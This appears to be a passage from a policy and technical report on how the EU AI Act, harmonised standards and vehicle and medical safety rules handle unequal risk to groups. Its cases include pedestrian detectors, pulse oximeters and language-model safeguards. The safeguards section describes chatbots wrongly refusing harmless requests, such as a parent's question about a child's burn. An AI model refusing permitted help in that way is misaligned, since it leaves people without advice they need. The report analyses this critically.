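For high-risk products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and the requirements of Articles 9, 10 and 15 become part of it. If that procedure involves an outside body, its inspectors will have to judge the provider's work on bias, even if they specialise in, for example, medical devices. Most Annex III systems need no outside assessment, so the provider of a hiring tool, or of the ambulance service's system, normally assesses its own compliance. Outside scrutiny is therefore more likely where the Act's starting point is physical safety than where it is people's rights.

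The Omnibus may loosen the connection between safety and fairness requirements for products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives at least equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. But product law is usually more detailed on injury than on discrimination, so the Commission will need to check that a substitute for Article 9 covers both.

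Once a system is in use, the Act treats both kinds of harm as serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a discriminatory error in the ambulance system delays help for a caller and the caller dies, the case meets the definition both as a death and as an infringement of those obligations.

Different authorities may still handle safety and fairness. Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act, while equality bodies and others enforce non-discrimination law. The amended Article 77 lets the latter obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The authorities must also help each other. An equality body investigating the ambulance service could therefore obtain the supplier's results for different groups,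 if the supplier had measured them.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from deployers that are public bodies, private companies providing public services, or users of certain credit and insurance systems. Before first use, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harms they face, and what it will do if those harms occur. The ambulance service would have to do this assessment, and a careful one would identify callers with limited language skills as a group at risk.

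The assessment covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. An AI system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device does not need one. Many systems that can injure people therefore fall outside the part of the Act that deals most directly with affected groups. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments and requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. These changes should save work, although data protection assessments may contain little about physical injury.

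### How the European standards divide the work

The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Providers can comply in other ways, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards, and their drafts carry the prefix "prEN".

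The standard closest to Article 9 is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). The British standards body BSI describes the standard's scope as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the standard covers all three in one process. The standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two suppliers of ambulance systems could therefore both follow it and accept different rates of missed emergencies, or different gaps between groups.

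Work on the risk standard has been slow. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters had finished a version in December and that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The draft sent out for comment is dated May 2026. The German consultation ran until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN.

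A separate draft standard, prEN 18283, covers bias. Its scope, as set out in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes bias from algorithm design choices as well as bias in data, so it is broader than the wording of Article 10. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026, and DIN lists an English edition for November.

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the draft's requirements for providers. They identify groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These grounds include language, so the groups should include callers who speak the national language poorly. For each risk, providers choose and justify a metric and set their error tolerances before testing. They record all this in a "bias profile" that becomes part of the technical documentation.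 They must test the data and the system's outputs, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended. The ambulance service's supplier might therefore have to compare urgency rankings between groups, but not survival rates.

Providers also have to show that a system is acceptable, rather than presume it is until somebody proves otherwise. This makes a large difference for small groups. Suppose a provider tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points between groups' error rates. In a test, the system misses 4 of 40 emergencies (10%) among people with limited language skills and 8% among everyone else. The measured gap is only two points, which would not be statistically significant in a conventional test. But with only 40 cases, the true gap could plausibly be almost ten points (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), even if the 8% is exact. The provider has therefore not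 shown that the system is within its tolerance. To do so with the same error rates, it would need about 270 emergencies from the smaller group.

The remaining standards cover the other technical and organisational duties. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft from May 2026, covers cybersecurity. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, went out for comment on 28 May. Its companion, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness and is still in development, as is prEN 18284, which covers the quality of datasets.

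Only the quality management standard, which covers how a provider organises its compliance work, is complete. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October. A provider can therefore get a presumption of conformity for its management system, but not yet for its work on risk or bias.

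The rate of missed emergencies in each group matters for three separate standards, on risk, bias, and accuracy. A supplier that gives each standard to a different team could set a limit on missed emergencies in one document and a tolerance for the gap between groups in another, without anyone comparing the two. It could avoid this by entering the bias profile's results in the risk register.

### Can product-safety methods deal with discrimination?

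Some legal scholars doubt that a method from product safety suits fundamental rights at all. Facebook's job advertisements illustrate why. As Napolitano recounts, the campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics 6% of the time. The advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's parent company, argued that its algorithm was meant to reach the people most interested in each job, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine. The Dutch and French equality bodies both found that Facebook delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way.

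Meta defended the gap by giving a reason for it, and no tolerance fixed in advance could have determined whether that reason was good enough. A skew that is harmless in selling running shoes can be unlawful in distributing job offers. Wachter and colleagues gave much the same reason for arguing that fairness cannot be automated.

The risk formula is also hard to apply to discrimination. Engineers can count deaths and injuries and compare their severity, at least roughly, but there is no comparable scale for being passed over for a job because of one's sex. Safety engineers also accept some residual risk, whereas one claimant can win an indirect discrimination case even if the system makes few errors overall.

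Courts and parliaments would normally make judgements about rights, but providers make them if standards leave the acceptable levels open, and technical committees would make them if standards set the levels. Those committees also have problems with transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to address transparency in the organisations that write the standards.

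The usual reply is that standard statistics can inform a judge's decision without replacing it. The statistic Wachter and colleagues favour, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people who lose out with its share of the people who benefit, first overall and then among people who are similar in some relevant respect.

Suppose 1,000 fluent speakers and 200 people with limited language skills call the ambulance service about either chest pain or a minor injury. In both groups, the system gives priority to 90% of calls about chest pain and 10% of calls about minor injuries.

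| Type of call | Fluent callers | Callers with limited language skills | Second group's share of priority calls | Second group's share of other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 800 | 100 | 11% | 11% |
| Minor injury | 200 | 100 | 33% | 33% |
| All calls | 1,000 | 200 | 12% | 28% |

Overall, the system seems to treat the second group much worse, since they make up 28% of the calls without priority but only 12% of those with it. The disparity disappears within each type of call, because a larger share of the second group called about minor injuries. A judge might accept this explanation, but would also want to know who classified the calls. If the system classified some heart attacks as minor injuries because it misunderstood the callers, dividing the figures by type of call would hide the discrimination. The calculation is the same whether or not the calls were classified correctly,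 so only somebody who knows the context can decide whether it is the right one.

EU discrimination law already allows for such evidence. Under the 2000 directive on racial equality, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none, and national rules may let claimants use statistics to establish those facts. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act's requirements, so a provider that stayed within its own tolerance could still lose a discrimination case.

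The objection is therefore convincing against treating a threshold as a verdict on discrimination, but much less so against requiring providers to measure and explain group differences. It is weakest when the difference is in physical risk. A safety engineer can count the injuries and deaths from the ambulance system's additional missed heart attacks, however a court would judge its group error gap.

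The reply depends on the evidence reaching somebody who can use it. Napolitano points out that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or what disparity it considered acceptable. The Facebook case began because a campaign group investigated. A caller who waited too long for an ambulance is unlikely to suspect the ranking system, so a great deal will depend on whether equality bodies use their right to request documents.

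### General-purpose models

Articles 9, 10 and 15 apply to systems with high-risk uses. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as large-scale risks from a model's advanced capabilities, including negative effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance.

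The Code treats discrimination as a possible systemic risk, but not as one of the four that signatories must always assess in full: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination comes under the broader heading of risks to fundamental rights, which signatories consider when they look for further systemic risks. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list, but the drafters later removed it.

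If a signatory decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, it can leave discrimination out of the rest of the process, including the assignment of responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must divide four tasks among their staff and management: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These tasks cover systemic risks, so the Code would not require anyone at the company to be responsible for discrimination. If another firm builds a high-risk system on the model, that firm must look for the bias under Articles 9 and 10, though it may know little about how the model acquired it.

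## Can a system pass an overall safety test and still be unsafe for one group?

It can, because an average counts each group only in proportion to its size. Take an invented test in which a pedestrian detector may miss at most 12% of the people. Adults make up 95% of them, and the detector misses 10% of the adults. Children make up the other 5%, and it misses 30% of the children. The overall miss rate is

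$$0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 11\%$$

so the detector passes, although it misses children three times as often as adults. It would still pass, just, if it missed half the children.

An average miss rate does not protect small groups. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the test and the detector misses all of them and 10% of everyone else, the overall miss rate is 10.9%.

An average also affects what developers work on. Lowering the adult miss rate by one point improves the overall figure by 0.95 points. The miss rate for children would have to fall by 19 points to produce the same improvement, so a team with a deadline will probably work on the adult rate.

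The limit could instead apply to worst-group performance, the system's performance on the group for which it does worst. The detector would then fail, at 30%. But somebody has to decide which groups to check, and the test has to include enough people from each.

### How large a test has to be

Suppose a system fails on average once in every 1,000 trials. The chance that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without failing is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. So if a system completes 3,000 trials with no failures, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, claiming a rate below $p$ with that confidence requires about $3/p$ trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed for the 1-in-1,000 claim rises to about 4,700.

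To make that claim for children, the assessor needs 3,000 trials with children. If children make up 5% of a random sample, the whole sample must include about 60,000 people. If only a tenth of those children appear after dark, making the same claim for children after dark requires a sample of about 600,000 people.

Developers can avoid most of this work by seeking out children specifically, in which case 3,000 are enough. They then have to weight the groups by their real shares when they calculate the overall rate, or the extra children will distort it.

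The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A video of one child crossing a road may supply 100 images, but if a detector misses the child in one of them because of a dark coat, it will probably miss the child in most of the others. A test on 3,000 such images of 30 children is therefore closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000.

Failure rates in research on pedestrian detectors are much higher, often 10% or more, so a modest-sized test can reveal a large gap between groups. Small gaps are harder to establish and can easily mislead, as the published results on skin tone show.

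### Two audits from 2019

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) examined skin tone in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, using street images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. They divided pedestrians into lighter and darker groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how readily skin burns. They kept only people who appeared large in the image, because annotators couldn't agree on the skin tone of small, distant figures.

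Average precision rewards a detector for finding people and penalises it for false detections. A detection counts only if the box the detector draws overlaps enough with the correct box. When the required overlap was at least 75%, eight detectors averaged 67.1% on this measure for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. When the required overlap was 50%, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%.

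The detectors therefore seem to have found both groups about equally well but located darker-skinned people less precisely. The gap of eleven points doesn't mean that the detectors missed eleven more people in every hundred. For emergency braking, finding the person at all matters most, though a badly placed box could still do harm, for example by making the car misjudge the distance.

Wilson and colleagues also tested possible explanations for the gap. It remained when they removed people who were partly hidden. Darkness did not explain it either, since one detector they trained themselves did worse on darker-skinned people by day and better on them at night. That night-time result rests on only 15 darker-skinned pedestrians.

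The test set had 387 lighter-skinned people and 100 darker-skinned ones. By the paper's calculation, a score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points in either direction, and confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The gap recurred across models and in the larger training set, which makes pure chance less likely, but its size is very uncertain on this evidence.

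The other audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), compared 33 detection methods on a standard set of photographs of people in streets and other urban places. It found that 27 methods missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. The average gap was about four percentage points across all the methods and seven across the top 24. Most methods also missed women more often than men, by about one point on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

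These results also come from only about 41 children, 7% of the 589 pedestrians in the test, so missing one more child raises a method's miss rate for children by more than two percentage points. Brandão's significance test compared miss rates across methods that were all run on the same children, so it can't show how well the result carries over to other children.

Brandão also pointed out a problem with judging a detector only by the gap between its miss rates for children and adults. The best detector in the audit missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it still found more children than the next-best detector did. A carmaker that chose the detector with the smallest gap could get one that misses more children.

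### Li and colleagues, and a skin-tone result that changed

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these demographic studies, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Four were general detectors that also recognise objects such as cars and traffic lights, and four were built specifically for pedestrians. Two annotators labelled age and gender by eye, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and largely unobstructed, so the test left out many of the hardest cases. A person counted as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the correct one enough to meet the 50% rule.

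In the final version of the study, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults on average, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The overall gap between women and men was 1.19 points, but at night the detectors missed women 3.37 points more often than men. They missed lighter-skinned people 0.44 points more often than darker-skinned people.

The finding on children is fairly solid. All eight detectors missed children more often, and the gap hardly changed when the researchers discarded up to four-fifths of the adults to make the data more balanced. With 591 labelled children, the sampling error is roughly four points either way, which is too small to explain a gap of twenty. The finding that the gap grows at night, from 22.45 to 25.48 points, is much weaker. The one dataset made up entirely of night images has 68 labelled children, so a detector's miss rate for them could be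 off by more than ten points.

The study also includes a real case like the invented example. Faster R-CNN, a general detector, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, but its overall miss rate was below 6% because children were only 3% of the people with age labels. PRNet, a pedestrian detector, missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children, so it was far worse for children even though its gap between the two groups was slightly smaller (17 points compared with 21).

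Li and colleagues attribute the age gap largely to size, because children fill less of the image and detectors generally struggle with small figures. The gap is just as dangerous whatever its cause. If a detector can only detect people who reach a certain height in the image, and it detects a 1.7-metre adult from 50 metres away, it will detect a 1.1-metre child from about 32 metres. A car that needs 40 metres to stop could stop in time for the adult but not for the child.

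The paper's first version, which appeared in August 2023, reported a large skin-tone gap. The third and final version, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which appeared in April 2024, no longer reports that large gap.

| Average gap in miss rates | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Children compared with adults | 19.67 points more | 20.14 points more |
| Women compared with men | 1.10 points more | 1.19 points more |
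| Darker-skinned compared with lighter-skinned people | 7.52 points more | 0.44 points fewer |

Almost all of the original skin-tone gap came from two of the general detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. In the first version, each missed about 39% of darker-skinned people, compared with 8% and 11% of lighter-skinned people. The other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a percentage point. In the final version, YOLOX and RetinaNet missed only 3% to 4% of darker-skinned people in dry weather, a lower rate than for lighter-skinned people. They also missed far fewer adults, with YOLOX's rate falling from 27% to about 13%. The pedestrian-specific detectors' rates barely changed. The most likely explanation is that the researchers corrected how they ran or scored the general detectors.

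The old figure spread widely before the revision. In August 2023, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported major biases by age and race. The OECD's incident database entry, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), classes the finding as an AI incident and describes the detectors as significantly less accurate for dark-skinned people. Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* gives the skin-tone gap as 7.5 percent. An assessor who relied on these pages would look for a skin-tone gap that the study no longer supports, and might pay too little attention to the age gap, which the study still supports.

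The two skin-tone studies are also less independent than they look. The final version used 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned pedestrians from BDD100K, the same numbers that Wilson and colleagues had labelled in their training images. The two studies do not settle whether current detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. The final results are evidence against a large average gap in these eight detectors, but they rely on one set of labels, mostly for people close to the camera.

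### Pose and hidden limbs

A group at higher risk can be defined by something other than demographics. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, examined how pedestrians stand and which parts of their bodies are hidden. Their dataset already recorded the positions of 17 body points, such as ankles and elbows, so a program could automatically sort about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities.

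In tests, eight detectors missed an average of 22% of pedestrians at the confidence setting used for the main comparisons. Hiding a point on the lower body, such as a knee or an ankle, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The miss rate was also 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride.

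The detectors' miss rate was 3.0 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car, and 6.3 points higher than for people with their backs to it. Somebody seen from the side is often crossing the road, so the detectors did worst in the position where a collision is most likely. The differences persisted when the researchers left out people who appeared smaller in the images, so distance doesn't explain them.

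A safety engineer would check whether the system detects people whose legs are together or hidden, because pedestrians often stand still at a kerb or cross from behind a parked car, but a fairness team working from a list of protected characteristics would not. The findings may also matter for protected groups. A parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a child. A wheelchair changes the outline of the lower body, on which these detectors seem to depend heavily, although Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test wheelchair users separately.

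The most accurate detector in the study, Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest gaps. In general, detectors that missed fewer people overall had more similar miss rates across poses. Part of this is arithmetic, because low miss rates leave less room for a large gap in percentage points. Still, the pattern gives some reason to think that better detection and more equal detection can go together.

### From missed pedestrians to crashes

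These studies tested research models on single camera images and did not measure crashes. Braking in a driverless car involves more steps than detecting a person in one image. Brandão noted that many driverless cars also use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that a car's sensors pick up the same person repeatedly as it approaches.

Repeated views reduce the risk for everybody, but they don't necessarily make it more equal. If a car got five independent looks at each person, with the average miss rates from Li and colleagues' final version, it would miss 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults all five times. Both risks would be far lower than with one look, but the children's would be about twenty times the adults', up from less than twice. Real looks aren't independent, because a child who is hard to see in one image is probably hard to see in the next. The change in the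 gap on the road therefore depends on how often the errors coincide, which a test on separate images can't measure.

Jie Zhang, who co-wrote the paper, told Government Technology that carmakers don't release details of their detection software but usually build it on the same open-source systems, so it very probably has the same biases. That is a reasonable suspicion, though a carmaker may have added training data, sensors and rules that change the result. Zhang was also discussing the findings of the paper's first version, which included a skin-tone gap that later disappeared.

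Figures from cars on the road look much better. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove more than 220 million miles without a driver through March 2026. It also reports that they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo also reports 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, a 93% reduction. This implies that its cars had about six or seven such crashes where human drivers would have had 93 or 94. A reduction this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that these cars overlook pedestrians as often as the research detectors do.

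But six or seven crashes are too few to compare children with adults. In an extreme, invented case, human drivers would have injured children in ten of 94 crashes, while the driverless cars had seven crashes and injured children in all of them. The risk would then have fallen by only 30% for children and by 100% for adults, and the overall reduction would still be 93%. There is no reason to think this happened, but the total alone cannot rule it out.

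More detailed crash statistics divide crashes by what happened rather than by who was hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crashes by automated driving systems and by human drivers, describes an earlier analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles that sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This breakdown helps engineers find weak points in the driving, but an assessor would also need the victims' characteristics to judge safety for children or wheelchair users.

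The safer the fleet is overall, the longer it takes to collect enough crash data to detect a difference between groups. Assessors therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as staged crossings with child-sized dummies or records of how early the car detected each person.

### Pulse oximeters

The evidence from medicine is stronger because doctors can check a device's reading against a blood sample taken from the same patient at the same moment. The clearest case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates how much oxygen is in the blood by shining red and infrared light through a finger. It isn't an AI system, but it has the same statistical problem, and researchers have studied it for much longer.

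During the covid-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service gave people oximeters to use at home. It told them to seek medical help if a reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models from that scheme on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples and measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had relied on ethnicity.

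The oximeters read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, for patients with darker skin than for patients with lighter skin. But when the blood sample showed 92% or less, a level at which the patient should have gone to an emergency department, the oximeters often read above 94%, which would not even have prompted a call for help. Depending on the model, this happened in 7.6% to 62.2% of these cases for darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. The rate for darker skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high.

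An invented example shows how a small shift can cause so many more misses. Suppose a patient's true level is 92%, and an oximeter's readings follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the readings will be above 94%. If the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high for another patient with the same true level, about 40% of that patient's readings will be above 94%. The change would barely show up in a test of typical error, because the root-mean-square error rises only from 2 points to 2.5. But patients and doctors act on a threshold, and a small error near it often changes their decision.

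Martin and colleagues found that the opposite error, a false alarm in which the reading was low but the patient's oxygen was adequate, became less common as skin tone darkened. In an emergency, a false alarm is usually less dangerous than a missed case of low oxygen. But an assessment that added both errors together could hide much of the difference between the groups.

The choice of oximeter also mattered a great deal. The worst model's miss rate for lighter skin (26.9%) was higher than the best model's miss rate for darker skin (7.6%).

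The patients in this study were on ventilators in intensive care, so the exact miss rates may differ for people using an oximeter at home, who are usually less ill. To get enough evidence on darker skin, the researchers recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would have contained. Still, only 150 of the 903 patients were in the darkest of the study's skin-tone categories.

Older research supports this. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found that 17 of 18 retrospective clinical studies reported errors related to ethnicity, mostly readings that were too high for patients likely to have darker skin. The exception was a study of 194 patients with covid-19. Estimates of the consequences vary more. In occult hypoxaemia, a patient's oxygen is dangerously low but the oximeter shows an acceptable level. *A review of the effect of skin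 pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes some studies in which this was three times as common in Black patients as in White patients, and another in which it was twice as common. Among infants the difference was small, at 9.2% compared with 7.7%.

The difference was larger in *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, a study of 1,061 children. The oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black patients and 5.8% of those from White patients. In American veterans' hospitals, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that readings from Black patients were both too high and less consistent. A doctor who had once checked an oximeter against a blood sample therefore had less reason to trust later readings if the patient was Black.

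Researchers understand the cause of this bias in pulse oximeters better than the causes of bias in most machine-learning models. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of the oximeter's light. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, by Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), traces the error to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths. Their mathematical model suggests that single-wavelength sources could reduce the error, but they have not yet shown this in patients.

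It is harder to say how many patients the error has harmed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, found too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about unequal clinical harm. Few studies exist, and most of them measured missed low oxygen and patients' outcomes separately instead of tracing the effect of one on the other. Patients whose low oxygen went unnoticed fairly consistently had worse outcomes, but they may also have been sicker to begin with. So even in this case, where the unequal error is well established, the resulting harm is still partly inferred. A safety assessor would normally act on such an inference, because hazard analysis is meant to reduce a risk before anyone can count the injuries.

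### Language-model safeguards

The safeguards on a chatbot can also work better for some people than for others. These are training and filters meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests and respond carefully to people in danger, such as someone who mentions suicide. They can fail by allowing a harmful exchange or by blocking a harmless one. Both failures can injure people. For example, a parent who asks about a child's burn and is refused loses time and possibly the only advice available.

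Safeguards are likely to work better in some languages than in others, because a developer with far more examples and testers in English than in Yoruba will find more of the English failures. An overall score could easily hide this difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of the harmful requests in a test are in English, and that the safeguards miss 2% of those and 15% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 3.3%, which would pass a limit of 5%.

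An assessor also has to measure wrongful blocking in each language, because the two error rates together indicate what is wrong. If the filter misses more harmful requests in one language but blocks fewer harmless ones, its threshold is probably too lenient for that language, much as the oximeters read too high for darker skin. If both errors are more common, the filter is worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests in that language, and moving the threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

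Dialects are easier to overlook than languages. Tests usually count speakers of a regional or ethnic dialect of English as English speakers, so a separate score for each language won't reveal problems that affect them. A filter might mistake friendly slang for abuse, or fail to recognise a cry for help in words that were rare in its training data. Detecting these errors requires examples from people who speak the dialect, because standard English with a few altered spellings is a poor substitute.

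Comparing languages fairly is also difficult. A translation can make a request sound more or less dangerous than the original, so fluent speakers need to check both the requests and the replies. They also have to distinguish refusals from failures to understand. If a model answers a dangerous question in Yoruba with nonsense, the answer gives no dangerous help, but the safeguard hasn't worked, and a later model that understands Yoruba better may give a harmful answer.

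The amount of evidence needed is the same as for pedestrians. To support a claim that the safeguards fail on fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests in each of forty languages, developers need about 120,000 test requests in total, with no failures. Generating requests is much cheaper than staging road crossings, but developers still need people who can judge the replies in each language.

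## How do safety rules for vehicles and medical devices treat groups at higher risk?

Detailed safety standards for vehicles and medical devices long predate frameworks for trustworthy AI. These standards implicitly require some fairness, because makers can't identify hazards properly without considering who is most likely to be injured. But they seldom require makers to compare groups, and they leave out most disadvantages that don't cause injury.

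### Faults and blind spots in cars

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers faults in a car's electronics. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and harm as physical injury to people. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". One could argue from that phrase that a risk concentrated on children is unreasonable even at a level that would be tolerable if everyone shared it. But the standard does not require carmakers to work out who bears a risk.

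The carmaker combines its ratings of a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability into an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Suppose a software fault makes a driverless car fail to respond to pedestrians. The injury could be fatal, nobody can intervene, and a city car is near pedestrians for more than a tenth of its driving time, so the level is D. If a similar fault affects only wheelchair users, and the car is near them for less than 1% of its driving time, the level is B. A wheelchair user in front of the car is in just as much danger, but less rigorous development is required because the group is small.

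Under ISO 26262, carmakers must not divide situations so finely that the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) drops inappropriately. If a carmaker describes the situation as "person in the road", the rating returns to D, the highest level. This broad description protects wheelchair users better than a separate entry would, although in an ordinary risk register it would hide their higher risk.

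A detector that misses children is usually not faulty in this sense, because its behaviour follows from its training. A companion standard from 2022, ISO 21448, covers such limitations. The carmaker searches for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van at dusk, and tries to reduce the number of dangerous situations it doesn't yet know about. It also sets an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to work. This domain can exclude snow, but it should include children for any car that uses ordinary streets, because the car can't avoid encountering them there.

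*From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems, gives engineers a starting list of such triggers. The review reports that systems can miss a wheelchair because of its low profile, and may confuse it with a small vehicle or a fixed obstacle. Canes, pushchairs and umbrellas change the outline of the body, and systems often treat people using them as background.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components and to the data that developers train and test them on. A team can therefore treat a shortage of wheelchair users in its images as a safety defect in the data. None of the three documents sets a minimum number of people from any group or a limit on the difference between groups' miss rates.

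### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The maker writes a safety case, and the standard supplies long lists of prompts about what the case should cover. According to the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec, the maker has to consider all the prompts and argue that the risk is acceptable. The prompts cover pedestrians and other road users. Borg and colleagues found the list of user groups for SMIRK, the braking prototype, in UL 4600.

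The maker must also support its detection claims with numbers. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the voting draft of UL 4600 required at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. A maker that reported those rates for each group in the list would have most of what a fairness assessor needs.

But UL, the safety organisation behind the standard, prescribes which topics a safety case must cover and sets no pass mark. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the case also defines "safe". The standard strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, which ISO 26262 does not require. The sum shows whether many small risks amount to a large one, but it also lets a low risk to most people offset a high risk to a few. A maker could honestly report that its car fails to detect wheelchair users more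 often than other people, and argue that they are too few to affect the total risk.

In June 2026, ANSI, the American standards institute, still listed the 2023 edition of UL 4600 as the latest. Safety cases may soon become compulsory for some vehicles. According to ULSE, the standard's publisher, a bill in the US Congress called the BUILD America 250 Act would require them for automated trucks operating between states. The manufacturer would have to show that its truck is at least as safe as one without automation. If regulators applied that test only to total harm, a truck could pass it while injuring more cyclists than a truck without automation would.

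### Shifting risk onto vulnerable people

Under the car industry's "positive risk balance" test, an automated vehicle should cause no more harm overall than human drivers do. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept this test as necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also want makers to minimise or eliminate risk transfer, in which total harm falls but a distinguishable group suffers more than before. Their examples include groups familiar from both road safety and discrimination law: road workers, children, people with restricted mobility, people with darker skin, and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing.

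Planning software can shift risk from a car's passengers to other road users without anyone intending it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) observe that recent software for planning a car's path minimises risk only from the car's own perspective, and argue that this does not reduce the risk for each road user. For example, a car that moves away from a lorry to protect its passengers may pass closer to a cyclist.

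In 2020, a European Commission group of 14 independent experts similarly recommended in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* that no category of road user should be at more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. The recommendation applies to every new model or software update, so a manufacturer can't use a good fleet average to offset a bad update. The experts also suggested using automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities between groups, measured by the harm each group suffers relative to the time it spends on the road.

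These tests can produce different results. In this invented example, wheelchair users account for 2% of the time pedestrians spend on the road.

| Pedestrians injured per year | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 90 | 45 | 9 |
| In wheelchairs | 10 | 15 | 8 |
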